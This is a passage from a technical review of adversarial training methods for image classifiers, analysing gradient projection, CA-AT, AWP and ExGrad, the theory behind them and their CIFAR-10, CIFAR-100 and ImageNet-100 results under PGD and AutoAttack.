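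The term "agreeing part" is also a little misleading. The vector the method keeps points along the natural update, and when the cosine between the two updates is low, most of that vector is perpendicular to the adversarial update. At a cosine of 0.1, the perpendicular component is about ten times as long as the agreeing component. Keeping only the agreeing component would just lengthen the adversarial step, so anything new that natural training contributes within a layer has to come from the perpendicular component. The cosine doesn't show whether that component helps or harms robustness.

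### The federated origin

The rule comes from federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train a shared model. Each client trains on its own data and sends only its weight update to a central server. *Principled Federated Domain Adaptation* (Jiang, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) studies the case where the model has to work well for one client with very little data, such as a small hospital. That client's gradient is right on average, but noisy because it has so little data. The other clients have plenty of data of a somewhat different kind, so their gradients are steady but biased.

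To compare ways of combining these gradients, Jiang and colleagues define the delta error. This is the expected squared distance between the combined gradient and the gradient that unlimited data from the small client would give, averaged over a range of weights. If the server uses only the small client's gradient, the delta error is the variance of that gradient, $\sigma^2$. If it uses only another client's gradient, the delta error is the squared bias, $d^2$. Giving the other client a weight of $\beta$ produces

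$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2+\beta^2d^2$$

When both $\sigma^2$ and $d^2$ are 1, an even mixture has an error of 0.5, half that of either gradient alone. The best weight on the other client's gradient is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+d^2)$, so the server should rely more on that client when the small client's gradient is noisier or the other client's bias is smaller.

The FedGP method reduces the bias further. It projects the small client's gradient onto the direction of the other client's and mixes in that projection instead of the other client's gradient. If the two gradients point away from each other, it mixes in zero.

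They tested it on three image collections, ColoredMNIST (coloured handwritten digits), VLCS (photographs from four sources) and TerraIncognita (wildlife camera pictures). In the ColoredMNIST test, the small client had only 0.1% of its data, and in the other two it had 5%. The table gives average accuracy for that client.

| Method | ColoredMNIST | VLCS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small client's gradient only | 82.1% | 78.7% | 67.2% |
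| Plain mixture, $\beta=0.5$ | 52.9% | 79.5% | 64.7% |
| Projection, $\beta=0.5$ | 82.4% | 80.7% | 71.2% |
| Plain mixture, estimated best $\beta$ | 82.7% | 83.8% | 74.6% |
| Projection, estimated best $\beta$ | 84.1% | 83.8% | 74.4% |

With a fixed weight, projection prevents most of the damage that a badly matched source can do. On ColoredMNIST, the plain mixture lost 29 points, while projection lost none. Projection gained 0.3 to 4 points over using the small client's gradient alone. Once the server estimated a good weight for each source, the plain mixture did about as well as projection on two of the three collections. In a separate test with noisy images, projection added about 15 points when the mismatch was large, and discarding conflicting gradients generally added only another one or two.

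Jiang and Singh apply this by treating adversarial training as the small client and natural training as the other. The analogy is loose, because adversarial training isn't short of data in the same way. It can make a perturbed copy of every clean image, so on CIFAR-10 both kinds of training have 50,000 images.

### Noise against bias

Jiang and Singh's Theorem 4.5 compares the delta errors of plain adversarial training and gradient projection. The reference point is now $g$, the adversarial update that unlimited data and a perfect classifier would give. The theorem uses the variance $V$, which is the expected squared distance from the actual adversarial update to $g$, and the squared bias $B$, which is the squared distance from the natural update to $g$. The delta error of plain adversarial training is $V$. For projection in a large network it is approximately

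$$(1-\beta)^2V+\beta^2\tau^2B$$

where $\tau$ is the sine of the angle between $u_n$ and $g-u_n$. Subtracting this from $V$ gives the theorem:

$$\Delta^2_{\text{AT}}-\Delta^2_{\text{GP}}\;\approx\;\beta(2-\beta)\,V-\beta^2\tau^2B$$

At $\beta=0.5$ the right-hand side is $0.75\,V-0.25\,\tau^2B$. The first term is the error removed by relying less on a noisy adversarial update, and the second is the error added by relying on a biased natural one. Projection has the smaller error whenever $\tau^2B<3V$.

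Jiang and Singh estimated these quantities while training a ResNet-18. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures.

| Epoch | $V$ | $\tau$ | $B/V$ | Reduction in delta error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4.6\times10^{-8}$ | 0.0071 | 15,000 | 55% |
| 10 | $2.0\times10^{-9}$ | 0.0052 | 48,000 | 42% |
| 15 | $7.0\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0036 | 65,000 | 54% |
| 20 | $6.4\times10^{-10}$ | 0.0038 | 59,000 | 54% |
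| 60 | $2.4\times10^{-11}$ | 0.0030 | 119,000 | 49% |

The estimated difference is positive at every epoch, as the theorem requires for a benefit, but this is only because $\tau$ is tiny. The squared bias is tens of thousands of times the variance, so a plain half-and-half mixture would have an enormous delta error.

A tiny $\tau$ is not evidence that the natural and adversarial updates point the same way. If $\rho$ is the angle between the natural update $u_n$ and the ideal adversarial update $g$, then $\tau$ equals $\|g\|\sin\rho$ divided by the distance between $u_n$ and $g$. It can be small because the angle is small, or because the natural update is very long and therefore far from $g$. At an angle of 60 degrees, for example, a $\tau$ of 0.0071 would mean that the natural update is more than 120 times as long as the ideal adversarial one.

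The same figures do support the choice of $\beta$. Jiang and Singh chose 0.5 partly because the coefficients $\beta(2-\beta)$ and $\beta^2$ differ most there, but this reason doesn't account for the sizes of $V$ and $\tau^2B$. The federated formula for the best weight includes both sizes, and with the measured values it gives weights between 0.43 and 0.56.

### What the theorem assumes

The federated analysis treats the other clients' gradients as fixed, so they share no noise with the small client's gradient. But in AT-GP, the natural and adversarial updates come from the same training images. If a few unusual images push both updates in the same wrong direction, mixing them won't remove the error.

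The analysis also assumes that the small client's gradient is right on average. This is reasonable for a hospital with randomly sampled patients, but the adversarial update can have a bias of its own. Adversarial examples depend on the network under attack, and training attacks the current, imperfect network rather than the perfect classifier that defines $g$. The theorem does not account for this bias.

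Of the three approximations that simplify the formula, the first treats the angle between the updates as unrelated to their size. The second assumes the noise is independent and equally large for every weight, so projecting it onto one direction keeps only a tiny share. In real networks, gradient noise tends to be stronger in some directions than in others, and the natural update may well lie along one of the stronger ones.

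The third approximation is to assume that the updates never conflict. In the exact formula, every conflict adds a term of $\beta^2\|g\|^2$ to account for shortening the adversarial step without replacing the part removed. Jiang and colleagues drop this term because conflicts were rare in their federated experiments. Jiang and Singh use the simplified formula, so their theorem omits the effect of halving the step in layers like layer 2 above.

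A smaller delta error also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. It raises a lower bound on how much a step reduces the loss, and the actual reduction can be larger than the bound. Jiang and Singh extend this bound to a whole training run by assuming that, at the current weights, fresh adversarial examples have no higher loss than those from the previous step. With a perfect attack, the fresh examples would normally have higher loss, since the attack picks the examples with the highest loss at those weights.

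### The formula in the algorithm

The theorem and the algorithm use different versions of the projection. In the theorem, the kept vector is the adversarial update projected onto the natural direction, so its length is the cosine times the length of the adversarial update. In the algorithm, it is the natural update multiplied by the cosine, so its length depends on the natural update's length instead. The two vectors are the same only when the updates have equal lengths.

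For layer 1, the theorem's version keeps (1, 0) and the algorithm's keeps (1.41, 0), a small difference. But if the natural update were (20, 0) instead of (2, 0), the theorem's version would still give a new step of (1, 0.5), while the algorithm's would give (7.57, 0.5). A very long natural update can therefore dominate the step in the algorithm's version but not in the theorem's.

If we ignore noise in the lengths and treat the whole network as one layer, the algorithm's version adds an extra error of

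$$\beta^2c^2\,\big(\|u_n\|-\|g\|\big)^2$$

When $\tau$ is as small as measured and the cosine is positive, the squared difference in length is almost exactly $B$. The extra error is then about $0.25\,c^2B$, and $B$ is far larger than $V$. With the epoch 5 figures, the algorithm's version has a smaller delta error than plain adversarial training only if the cosine is below about 0.012, and by epoch 60 the limit is about 0.004. At such cosines the algorithm keeps around 1% of the natural update or less, and is close to just halving the adversarial step.

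This calculation means that the theorem and the measurements don't explain why the algorithm's formula should work. The calculation is rough, since the algorithm works layer by layer and the figures are estimates. It doesn't show that the algorithm fails, because a large delta error is compatible with good accuracy. Jiang and Singh describe the operation in words as projecting the adversarial update towards the natural one, which fits the theorem better than it fits their formula.

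### Results on CIFAR-10

Jiang and Singh tested the method on a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack with the usual budget of 8/255. For training they used AutoAttack's version of PGD, which sets the step size automatically.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 84.2% | 47.4% |
| With gradient projection | 84.5% | 48.3% |
| With gradient projection, after 40 natural epochs | 84.9% | 48.3% |

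Projection raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 0.3. Because both rose, the method did more than move along the usual trade-off between them, which is all that changing $\beta$ in TRADES would do. Starting from a naturally trained network added 0.4 points of clean accuracy and no robustness.

The gains are small enough for chance to matter. Jiang and Singh report results over five random seeds only for experiments with several kinds of perturbation, so this comparison has no measure of spread. If the spread is similar to the 0.2 to 0.4 points that Wang and colleagues found for the same type of network, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 0.6 points. A gain of 0.3 could then easily be due to chance, and a gain of 0.9 would be suggestive.

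The plain baseline also varies between teams. Wang and colleagues' was lower, at 46.74% robust accuracy. Jiang and Singh's tables include another adversarially trained ResNet-18, from a 2022 paper by Croce and Hein, with 83.7% clean and 48.1% robust accuracy. The three plain baselines span 1.4 points of robust accuracy, more than the gain from projection, and the best of them is only 0.2 points behind the projected network. A somewhat better recipe for plain adversarial training could therefore produce a gain of similar size, although this comparison can't show that projection has no effect, because the recipes differ.

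The method adds only about 8% to the time adversarial training takes. On one A100 graphics processor, each adversarial epoch takes 78 seconds, and the method adds a 6-second natural epoch and a 0.04-second projection. Over 80 epochs, the extra time would be enough for about six more epochs of adversarial training alone.

The full RAMP framework adds a loss that brings the network's predictions under different kinds of attack closer together. A ResNet-18 trained this way from scratch had 81.2% clean accuracy and classified 44.6% of images correctly under all of the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. These results reflect both the loss and the projection, so they are little help in judging the projection alone.

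### Would a shorter step do as well?

Halving every adversarial update and ignoring natural training altogether would also reduce noise. We can work out the delta error of this simpler method in the same way as for projection, using $\rho$ again for the angle between $u_n$ and $g$:

$$\text{shorter step:}\quad(1-\beta)^2V+\beta^2\|g\|^2$$

$$\text{projection:}\quad(1-\beta)^2V+\beta^2\|g\|^2\sin^2\rho$$

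The second line is the theorem's formula with $\tau^2B$ written out. The noise term is the same in both lines, so the theorem's factor of 0.75 comes entirely from shortening the adversarial update and would be there even if natural training contributed nothing. The natural update replaces some of the distance lost by shortening the step, and the amount depends on the angle.

Suppose $V$ and $\|g\|^2$ are both 1, so plain adversarial training has a delta error of 1. Halving the step lowers this to 0.5. When the cosine between the natural and adversarial updates is 0.3, projection lowers it to 0.48, so the shorter step alone provides about 96% of the improvement. At a cosine of 0.9, projection lowers the error to 0.30, and the shorter step provides 71% of the improvement. Natural training makes a large contribution here only when the two updates are well aligned.

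The shorter step is also a form of weight averaging. Where the natural update contributes nothing to a layer, the new weights are halfway between the weights before and after the adversarial epoch. Repeating this every epoch smooths the weights' path through training. In layers where the two updates agree, the average also includes part of the natural update.

Averaging can help adversarial training without any natural updates. In Pan's experiment with one-step attacks, a running average of recent weights was still robust after the latest weights had collapsed. Jiang and Singh didn't use one-step attacks, so their network may not have been at risk of this collapse. But they compared every method at its last checkpoint, which favors averaging because without it, the last checkpoint depends more on noise in the final updates.

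In conflicting layers, AT-GP keeps only half of each epoch's update, which is roughly like using a lower learning rate throughout training. Jiang and Singh trained for 70 epochs at a learning rate of 0.05 and 10 more at 0.005. If these rates were slightly too high for plain adversarial training, lowering them could raise accuracy by itself.

The appendix has no control for either explanation. The simplest control would halve the adversarial update in every layer without adding the natural update, and keep the rest of the recipe the same. If that network also reached 48.3%, the natural update would be unnecessary for the gain in robustness. A second control could replace each layer's natural update with one from another layer of the same shape, rescaled to the original's length. This would keep the size of the added update but remove its connection to the layer's task.

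A third control would replace the natural epoch with a second adversarial epoch that uses the images in a different order. If the noise in the two adversarial updates is independent, averaging them halves the variance and adds no bias. Jiang and Singh estimate that projection reduces delta error by about the same amount. This control would take 78 seconds per epoch instead of 6. If it gave the same accuracy as projection, natural training could still be useful as a faster way to reduce noise, even if the network learned nothing from it that it doesn't learn from adversarial training.

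### Certified training

Researchers have since applied the same rule to certified training, where the aim is to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. AutoAttack can't prove this because it may miss a harmful perturbation. Interval bound propagation, a common way to get certificates, starts with a range for each pixel that covers every allowed change, then computes the range of possible values in each layer. The image is certified if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

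Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, use this approach in CURE, a framework that trains a network to be certifiably robust to several kinds of perturbation. They run a natural epoch and a certified epoch from the same weights and compare the two updates layer by layer. They scale each layer's natural update by its cosine with the certified update, and discard it if the cosine is zero or less. The mixing weight is again 0.5. Certified training usually starts with a small perturbation budget and raises it gradually, and CURE applies the projection only after the budget reaches its full size.

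Their main measure is union accuracy, the share of images certified against all the perturbation types at once. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, training on the worse of the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ losses gave 16.8%. Aligning the bounds for the two perturbation types added 6.8 points, and gradient projection added another 2.7, to reach 26.3%. The gain from projection is three times AT-GP's gain in robust accuracy, but it is on a different measure and from a much lower starting point.

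Clean accuracy, however, fell from 51.5% without the two techniques to 49.5% with both, so adding natural updates produced no net gain on clean images. Fine-tuning a network already certified against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, with alignment but not projection, gave a higher union accuracy of 29.3%, though clean accuracy was only 40.2%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, a simpler method that splits each batch between the two perturbation types reached 23.5% union accuracy, compared with 22.4% for alignment and projection.

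Changing the mixing weight made little difference to CURE's results. This makes the method easy to tune, but provides no evidence that the amount of natural update matters much. The ablation compares training with and without the whole projection step, so the shorter certified update could again explain some of the gain. CURE comes from the same research group as RAMP, and no independent replication of either result seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

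## When the clean gradient conflicts with the adversarial one

Gradient projection discards a layer's natural update when it points against the adversarial one. Researchers call this gradient conflict, which strictly means that the two gradients have a negative cosine. Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training (CA-AT) deals with it by turning each training step towards the clean gradient, but its large gains don't persist when models are tested with AutoAttack. ExGrad, a more recent method, usually does the reverse by subtracting some of the clean gradient, though its steps still point along the clean gradient on average.

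### A measure of conflict

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that the usual weighted sum of clean and adversarial losses gives a poor trade-off because the gradients of the two losses conflict. With $g_c$ for the clean gradient and $g_a$ for the adversarial one, they measure the conflict as

$$\mu=\|g_c\|\,\|g_a\|\,\big(1-\cos(g_c,g_a)\big)$$

$\mu$ is meant to be small only when both losses have nearly converged and the gradients agree, but it depends on the gradients' lengths as well as the angle between them. Two gradients of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 have a $\mu$ of 10, while two gradients of length 1 in opposite directions have a $\mu$ of 2. In the linear example with one weak feature, the two directions are 13 degrees apart and $\mu$ is about 0.0017. With 100 weak features, the cosine is negative, yet $\mu$ is about fifty times smaller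 because the clean gradient has almost vanished.

The main theorem limits how large $\mu$ can be at a given perturbation budget. Its proof rests on an identity that holds for any two vectors:

$$\mu=\tfrac12\Big(\|g_a-g_c\|^2-\big(\|g_a\|-\|g_c\|\big)^2\Big)$$

So $\mu$ is at most half the squared distance between the gradients. To first order, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the weight gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the gradient's derivatives with respect to the input. This gives $\mu\le\tfrac12\lambda\|\delta\|^2$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H^\top H$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, a perturbation to an image with $d$ values satisfies $\|\delta\|^2\le d\epsilon^2$. Xue and colleagues use $d^2\epsilon^2$, which is also a valid bound but 3,072 times looser for a CIFAR-10 image.

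This is only an upper bound on $\mu$, so $\mu$ could stay flat while the bound rises with the budget. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ also depends on the weights, which change when the model is trained with a different budget. The bound doesn't limit the angle either, since very short gradients satisfy it in any direction.

The evidence that conflict grows with the budget therefore has to come from experiments. Xue and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from twos, with equal weights on the clean and adversarial losses and budgets from 0.05 to 0.3. The worst perturbation has an exact formula in this model, so a weak attack can't distort the result. $\mu$ rose roughly with the square of the budget, and the clean and adversarial gradients of individual images formed more clearly separate clusters as the budget grew. Clean and robust accuracy both fell, which Xue and colleagues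 attribute to the conflict. But a larger budget also makes the task harder, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

They also found a positive $\mu$ when training ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and when using several different attacks. This is weak evidence of conflict, because $\mu$ is positive whenever the two gradients are not perfectly aligned.

### Turning the step towards the clean gradient

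For each batch, CA-AT computes the cosine $\phi$ between the two gradients and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$, usually 0.8 or 0.9. If $\phi$ is above the threshold, the program uses the clean gradient alone. Otherwise it adds just enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one for the sum to have a cosine of $\gamma$ with the clean gradient:

$$g_*=g_a+\frac{\|g_a\|}{\|g_c\|}\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\phi^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}-\phi\right)g_c$$

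Suppose both gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular, and $\gamma$ is 0.8. The program adds 1.33 times the clean gradient to the adversarial one, and the resulting step has a cosine of 0.8 with the clean gradient and 0.6 with the adversarial one. At this threshold, every step is within 37 degrees of the clean gradient. If the cosine between the original gradients is below −0.6, the step raises the adversarial loss to first order. Xue and colleagues accept this kind of bias toward the clean gradient because they give clean accuracy priority.

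They motivate the rule with the case of two equal and opposite gradients, which cancel when averaged and leave training stuck. Their formula has the same problem, because at $\phi=-1$ the bracket equals 1 and the sum is again zero.

The switch at the threshold is a more serious concern. The step is almost entirely adversarial just below the threshold and entirely clean just above it. A high cosine can mean that the attack has stopped working, as happens in catastrophic overfitting, and CA-AT would then stop training on adversarial examples.

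The table shows published accuracy results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The baseline gives the clean and adversarial losses equal weight.

| Test | Baseline | CA-AT, $\gamma=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 47.0% | 74.4% |
| AutoPGD, 8/255 | 40.0% | 63.0% |
| PGD, 32/255 | 38.8% | 70.3% |

The same CA-AT network, however, scored 35.2% under AutoAttack, 39 points below its PGD score and about 12 points below the plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Wang and colleagues. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 produced the usual trade-off, increasing clean accuracy to 90.1% but cutting accuracy under AutoAttack to 24.7%.

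The last row of the table is another reason for caution, because PGD was probably too weak a test for both networks. A budget of 32/255 lets the attacker shift every colour value by up to an eighth of its range, yet CA-AT lost only four points and the baseline only eight compared with the usual budget.

Xue and colleagues tried to rule out misleading gradients by using Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. CA-AT scored 73.4% and the baseline 68.1%. But a network with no adversarial training scored 70.3%, so this version of the attack was too weak to separate robust networks from fragile ones. The CIFAR-10 results are good evidence that CA-AT improves clean accuracy, but not that it improves robustness. Its gains on CIFAR-100 were smaller.

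### Less conflict, same accuracy

A method can also reduce gradient conflict without improving the network. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) studied networks trained with classification losses on both clean and attacked images, plus an invariance loss that penalises differences between the network's internal representations of an image and its attacked copy. The paper measured conflict between the classification and invariance losses, which are closely related to the clean and adversarial losses but not the same pair.

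For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses had an average cosine similarity of 0.06 and opposite signs on more than 40% of the parameters. Two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs on about half, so these seem closer to unrelated than opposed.

Waseda and colleagues trace the problem to one half of the invariance loss. The loss pulls the attacked representation towards the clean one, which removes the effect of the attack, but it also pulls the clean representation towards the attacked one, which can spoil it. A stop-gradient operation removes the harmful pull by treating the clean representation as fixed. They also tested separate batch normalisation, where clean and attacked images each get their own layers for rescaling the network's internal signals during training.

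| Change to the ResNet-18 | Cosine | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 82.93% | 46.50% |
| Stop-gradient | 0.68 | 82.47% | 45.21% |
| Separate normalisation | 0.14 | 84.35% | 47.96% |
| Both | 0.59 | 85.51% | 49.30% |

The stop-gradient brought the two gradients into much closer agreement, but both accuracies fell. Separate normalisation raised both accuracies while hardly changing the cosine between the gradients. The stop-gradient helped this network only when combined with separate normalisation, although a WideResNet-34-10 gained slightly from the stop-gradient alone.

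Removing the harmful pull can still help. In a modified version of TRADES with separate normalisation, the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy from 82.13% to 85.62%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 48.97% to 48.58%. But a higher cosine similarity between gradients does not by itself show that a method has improved the trade-off.

### Perturbing the weights

ExGrad builds on adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. AWP addresses robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness keeps rising on its training images but falls on new ones. After 200 epochs of plain adversarial training, one of their networks resisted attacks on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images.

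AWP attacks the weights as well as the images. It first makes PGD examples, then moves the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on those examples. It limits each layer's change to a set fraction of the norm of that layer's weights, typically 0.5% or 1%. The limit has to be relative because in many networks one can multiply a layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any output. AWP computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, then restores the original weights and updates them with that gradient. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

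On a WideResNet-34-10, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain adversarial training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. It added about 8% to training time. Random weight perturbations of the same size had almost no effect. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's benefit mainly to reduced robust overfitting and reports that large weight perturbations reduce robustness.

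### How ExGrad chooses its step

Ye and colleagues designed ExGrad around the margin, which for a network with several classes is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. Lowering a loss doesn't necessarily raise the margin on every attacked image, so ExGrad measures what each candidate step does to the margins before choosing one. For each batch, the program works as follows:

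1. It makes PGD examples and finds AWP's perturbation of the weights.
2. It computes three gradients: the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient at the current weights, and the adversarial gradient at the perturbed weights.
3. It takes a trial step along each gradient at a tenth of the learning rate, records how the margins on the PGD examples change, and restores the weights.
4. It uses these changes to predict the margins for any combination of the gradients, and picks the combination with the best predicted result. Images with small or negative margins count for more.
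5. It takes one real step with the combined gradient.

The three coefficients $k_c$, $k_a$ and $k_w$, for the clean, adversarial and perturbed-weight gradients, have to satisfy

$$k_c+k_a+k_w=1,\qquad \sqrt{k_c^2+k_a^2+k_w^2}\le R$$

None of the coefficients has to be positive. The radius $R$ controls how unequal they can be. At the smallest possible radius, about 0.58, each has to be one third. The constraints allow the clean coefficient to go as low as −0.12 at $R=0.8$, −0.33 at $R=1$ and −0.53 at $R=1.2$.

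In tests on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-4, the program soon assigned a negative clean coefficient to almost every batch. At $R=0.8$, the share was 58% in the first epoch and quickly approached 100%. At $R=1$, the average coefficients at the selected checkpoints were −0.326, 0.601 and 0.725. The clean coefficient was almost as low as the constraint allows, so the radius, which the researchers set, largely determines how much of the clean gradient ExGrad subtracts.

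Ye and colleagues tested whether the sign matters by fixing the clean coefficient and letting the program set the other two. The results are averages over three runs at $R=1$.

| Clean coefficient | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.91% | 55.53% |
| 0 | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| −0.1 | 81.81% | 57.12% |
| −0.2 | 81.17% | 57.40% |
| Chosen for each batch | 81.19% | 58.95% |

Lowering the clean gradient's coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2 raises PGD accuracy by 1.87 points and reduces clean accuracy by 3.74. Subtracting the clean gradient has a different effect from leaving it out, but it mostly trades clean accuracy for PGD accuracy. Choosing the coefficients for each batch raises PGD accuracy by another 1.55 points over the −0.2 setting, with the same clean accuracy.

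Because the coefficients sum to 1, lowering the clean coefficient from 0.1 to −0.2 also raises the total weight on the adversarial gradients from 0.9 to 1.2. Part of the gain might come from this extra weight. Ye and colleagues tested whether step length matters in the full method by rescaling each combined gradient to the length of AWP's gradient. PGD accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points at every radius, so length explains little of the full method's gain. They did not repeat this control with fixed coefficients.

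They also tried removing one gradient at a time, and none of the remaining pairs matched the full method's PGD accuracy. They conclude that subtraction requires both adversarial gradients. The experiment can't support this, because at $R=1$ neither of two coefficients that sum to 1 can be negative, so no pair could have subtracted a gradient.

### ExGrad under AutoAttack

Gains under PGD do not always carry over to AutoAttack. Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. ImageNet-100 contains photographs from 100 of ImageNet's classes, and the perturbation budget for it is 4/255.

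| Data and network | AWP | $R=0.8$ | $R=1.0$ | $R=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 82.62 / 51.07 | 83.75 / 51.25 | 81.19 / 50.71 | 79.77 / 49.96 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.13 / 53.51 | 85.30 / 53.98 | 84.58 / 52.65 | 83.27 / 51.00 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 53.96 / 25.78 | 57.80 / 27.53 | 54.32 / 27.63 | 50.70 / 26.77 |
| ImageNet-100, WideResNet-28-4 | 73.02 / 43.21 | 73.53 / 45.36 | 71.24 / 45.57 | 69.07 / 44.57 |

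On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, switching from AWP to ExGrad at $R=1.2$ raised accuracy under PGD by 2.75 points but lowered it under AutoAttack by 1.11. ExGrad picks its coefficients to improve margins on PGD examples, and a large radius seems to overfit the network to that attack. At $R=0.8$, the AutoAttack gains on CIFAR-10 were 0.18 and 0.47 points, about as large as the variation between runs.

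CIFAR-100 gives the best evidence for the method. At $R=0.8$, clean accuracy rose by 3.84 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.75, both well beyond the variation between runs, so the method did more than trade one for the other. It is unclear whether subtraction caused these gains, because the tests with fixed coefficients used only CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, AWP is a weak baseline. Plain adversarial training reached 75.86% clean accuracy and 44.81% under AutoAttack. Compared with that, ExGrad at $R=0.8$ was half a point more robust but more than two points less accurate on clean images.

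Ye and colleagues reported all results for each run from the checkpoint with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. Picking the best epoch on the test images makes the scores somewhat too high. They applied the same rule to every method, so this affects the comparison less, but a separate validation set would have avoided the problem.

ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long per epoch as AWP and 1.72 times as long as plain adversarial training.

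### Why subtraction still leaves a clean component

A negative clean coefficient doesn't mean that the network moves against the clean gradient. The two adversarial gradients usually point partly along the clean one, so they put back some of what the program subtracts. Ye and colleagues measure what remains as

$$p=\frac{g\cdot g_c}{\|g_c\|^2}$$

where $g$ is the combined gradient. To first order, the combined step lowers the clean loss by $p$ times as much as a full clean step would.

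If each adversarial gradient has a component along the clean gradient that is half as long as the clean gradient, then with the average coefficients at $R=1$ the adversarial gradients contribute $1.326\times0.5=0.663$. The subtraction removes 0.326, so $p$ is about 0.34. The step still lowers the clean loss, but more slowly.

In the last 50 epochs of training, the average $p$ was 0.732 at $R=0.8$, 0.270 at $R=1$ and 0.145 at $R=1.2$. It was never negative at $R=0.8$ and was negative for 0.9% of batches at $R=1$. At $R=1.2$, 22% of batches had steps that went against the clean gradient. This radius also had the lowest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10.

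### Adding and subtracting

ExGrad's negative coefficients may seem to contradict gradient projection, which gained slightly from adding natural updates. The experiments are too different for that conclusion.

ExGrad evaluates the clean gradient by its effect over a tenth of a single batch step, whereas Jiang and Singh add the result of a whole natural epoch. A direction that does little for the margins on the current batch could still help over many steps. Dong and colleagues found one such benefit when they trained networks on random labels. PGD training failed to converge, but adding the clean loss made its gradients steadier early on, and training succeeded. A test of immediate margins would miss this benefit, although it concerns how well a network can fit its training data, not robustness on new images.

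The baselines also differ. Gradient projection started from plain adversarial training, while ExGrad already includes AWP, which may provide some of the same stability. One of ExGrad's pair tests is closer to the projection experiment. It left out AWP and let the program choose any nonnegative mix of the clean and adversarial gradients. The network reached 83.38% clean and 53.37% PGD accuracy, versus 83.00% and 53.41% for plain adversarial training, so adding the clean gradient batch by batch brought no measurable robustness. This fits the suspicion that the gain from projection comes more from its shorter adversarial steps than from natural training, although projection used longer updates and treated each layer separately.

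The clearest case for subtraction also depends on PGD, whereas Jiang and Singh measured their gain under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy peaked at the smallest radius, so there is little sign that strong subtraction helps against a varied set of attacks.

Finally, each method optimises something different, so a natural component can be too large for one method's goal and too small for another's. CA-AT protects clean accuracy, projection keeps natural updates only where they agree with adversarial ones, and ExGrad maximises margins on attacked training images. ExGrad's objective does not include clean accuracy, so the program gives some up when the radius allows it.

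### Images near the decision boundary

Xue and colleagues suspected that only some training images cause serious conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients, but left the question for later work. Images near the decision boundary may be among them. Wang and colleagues found that weakening the perturbations on these images improved clean accuracy with hardly any loss of robustness, while doing so on images further from the boundary reduced robustness substantially.

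Their explanation is that the images and the network's internal representations of them are misaligned. Adversarial training requires the network to give the same label to every version of an image within the perturbation budget. They argue that, near the boundary, fully perturbed images don't contain patterns that the network can learn and apply to new images. The network instead bends its decision boundary around individual training examples, and similar images can end up with very different representations.

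As a remedy they propose a target called Robust Alignment. If $h(x)$ is the representation of an image in some layer and $\Delta$ is an adversarial perturbation, then for every $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$h(x+t\Delta)-h(x)=t\,\big(h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\big)$$

Half the perturbation should move the representation half as far. The label has to stay the same, but the representation is free to change.

This differs from the invariance loss, which is meant to keep the representation fixed. Some measurements by Waseda and colleagues support the freer target. With the plain invariance loss, representations of clean and attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.9985, the highest of the methods they compared, but the network separated the classes relatively poorly. Their improved method had a cosine similarity of 0.945 and much better accuracy.

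Wang and colleagues built a training method on this idea. It attacks images near the boundary with a tenth of the budget. It also attacks two differently cropped or flipped versions of each image and blends them. It then trains the network to match its prediction for the blend to the average of its predictions for the two unattacked versions, weighted in the same proportions as the blend. On CIFAR-10, the method raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 0.8 points, to 83.69%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points, to 47.94%. A WideResNet-28-10 gained 0.8 points under AutoAttack and kept the same clean accuracy.

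The evidence that misalignment is the cause is indirect, because it comes from changes in accuracy rather than measurements of the representations. Neither team has compared the gradients of images near the boundary with those of other images, so we don't know whether the images that reduce clean accuracy are the ones whose gradients conflict.

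## Which features the two regimes learn

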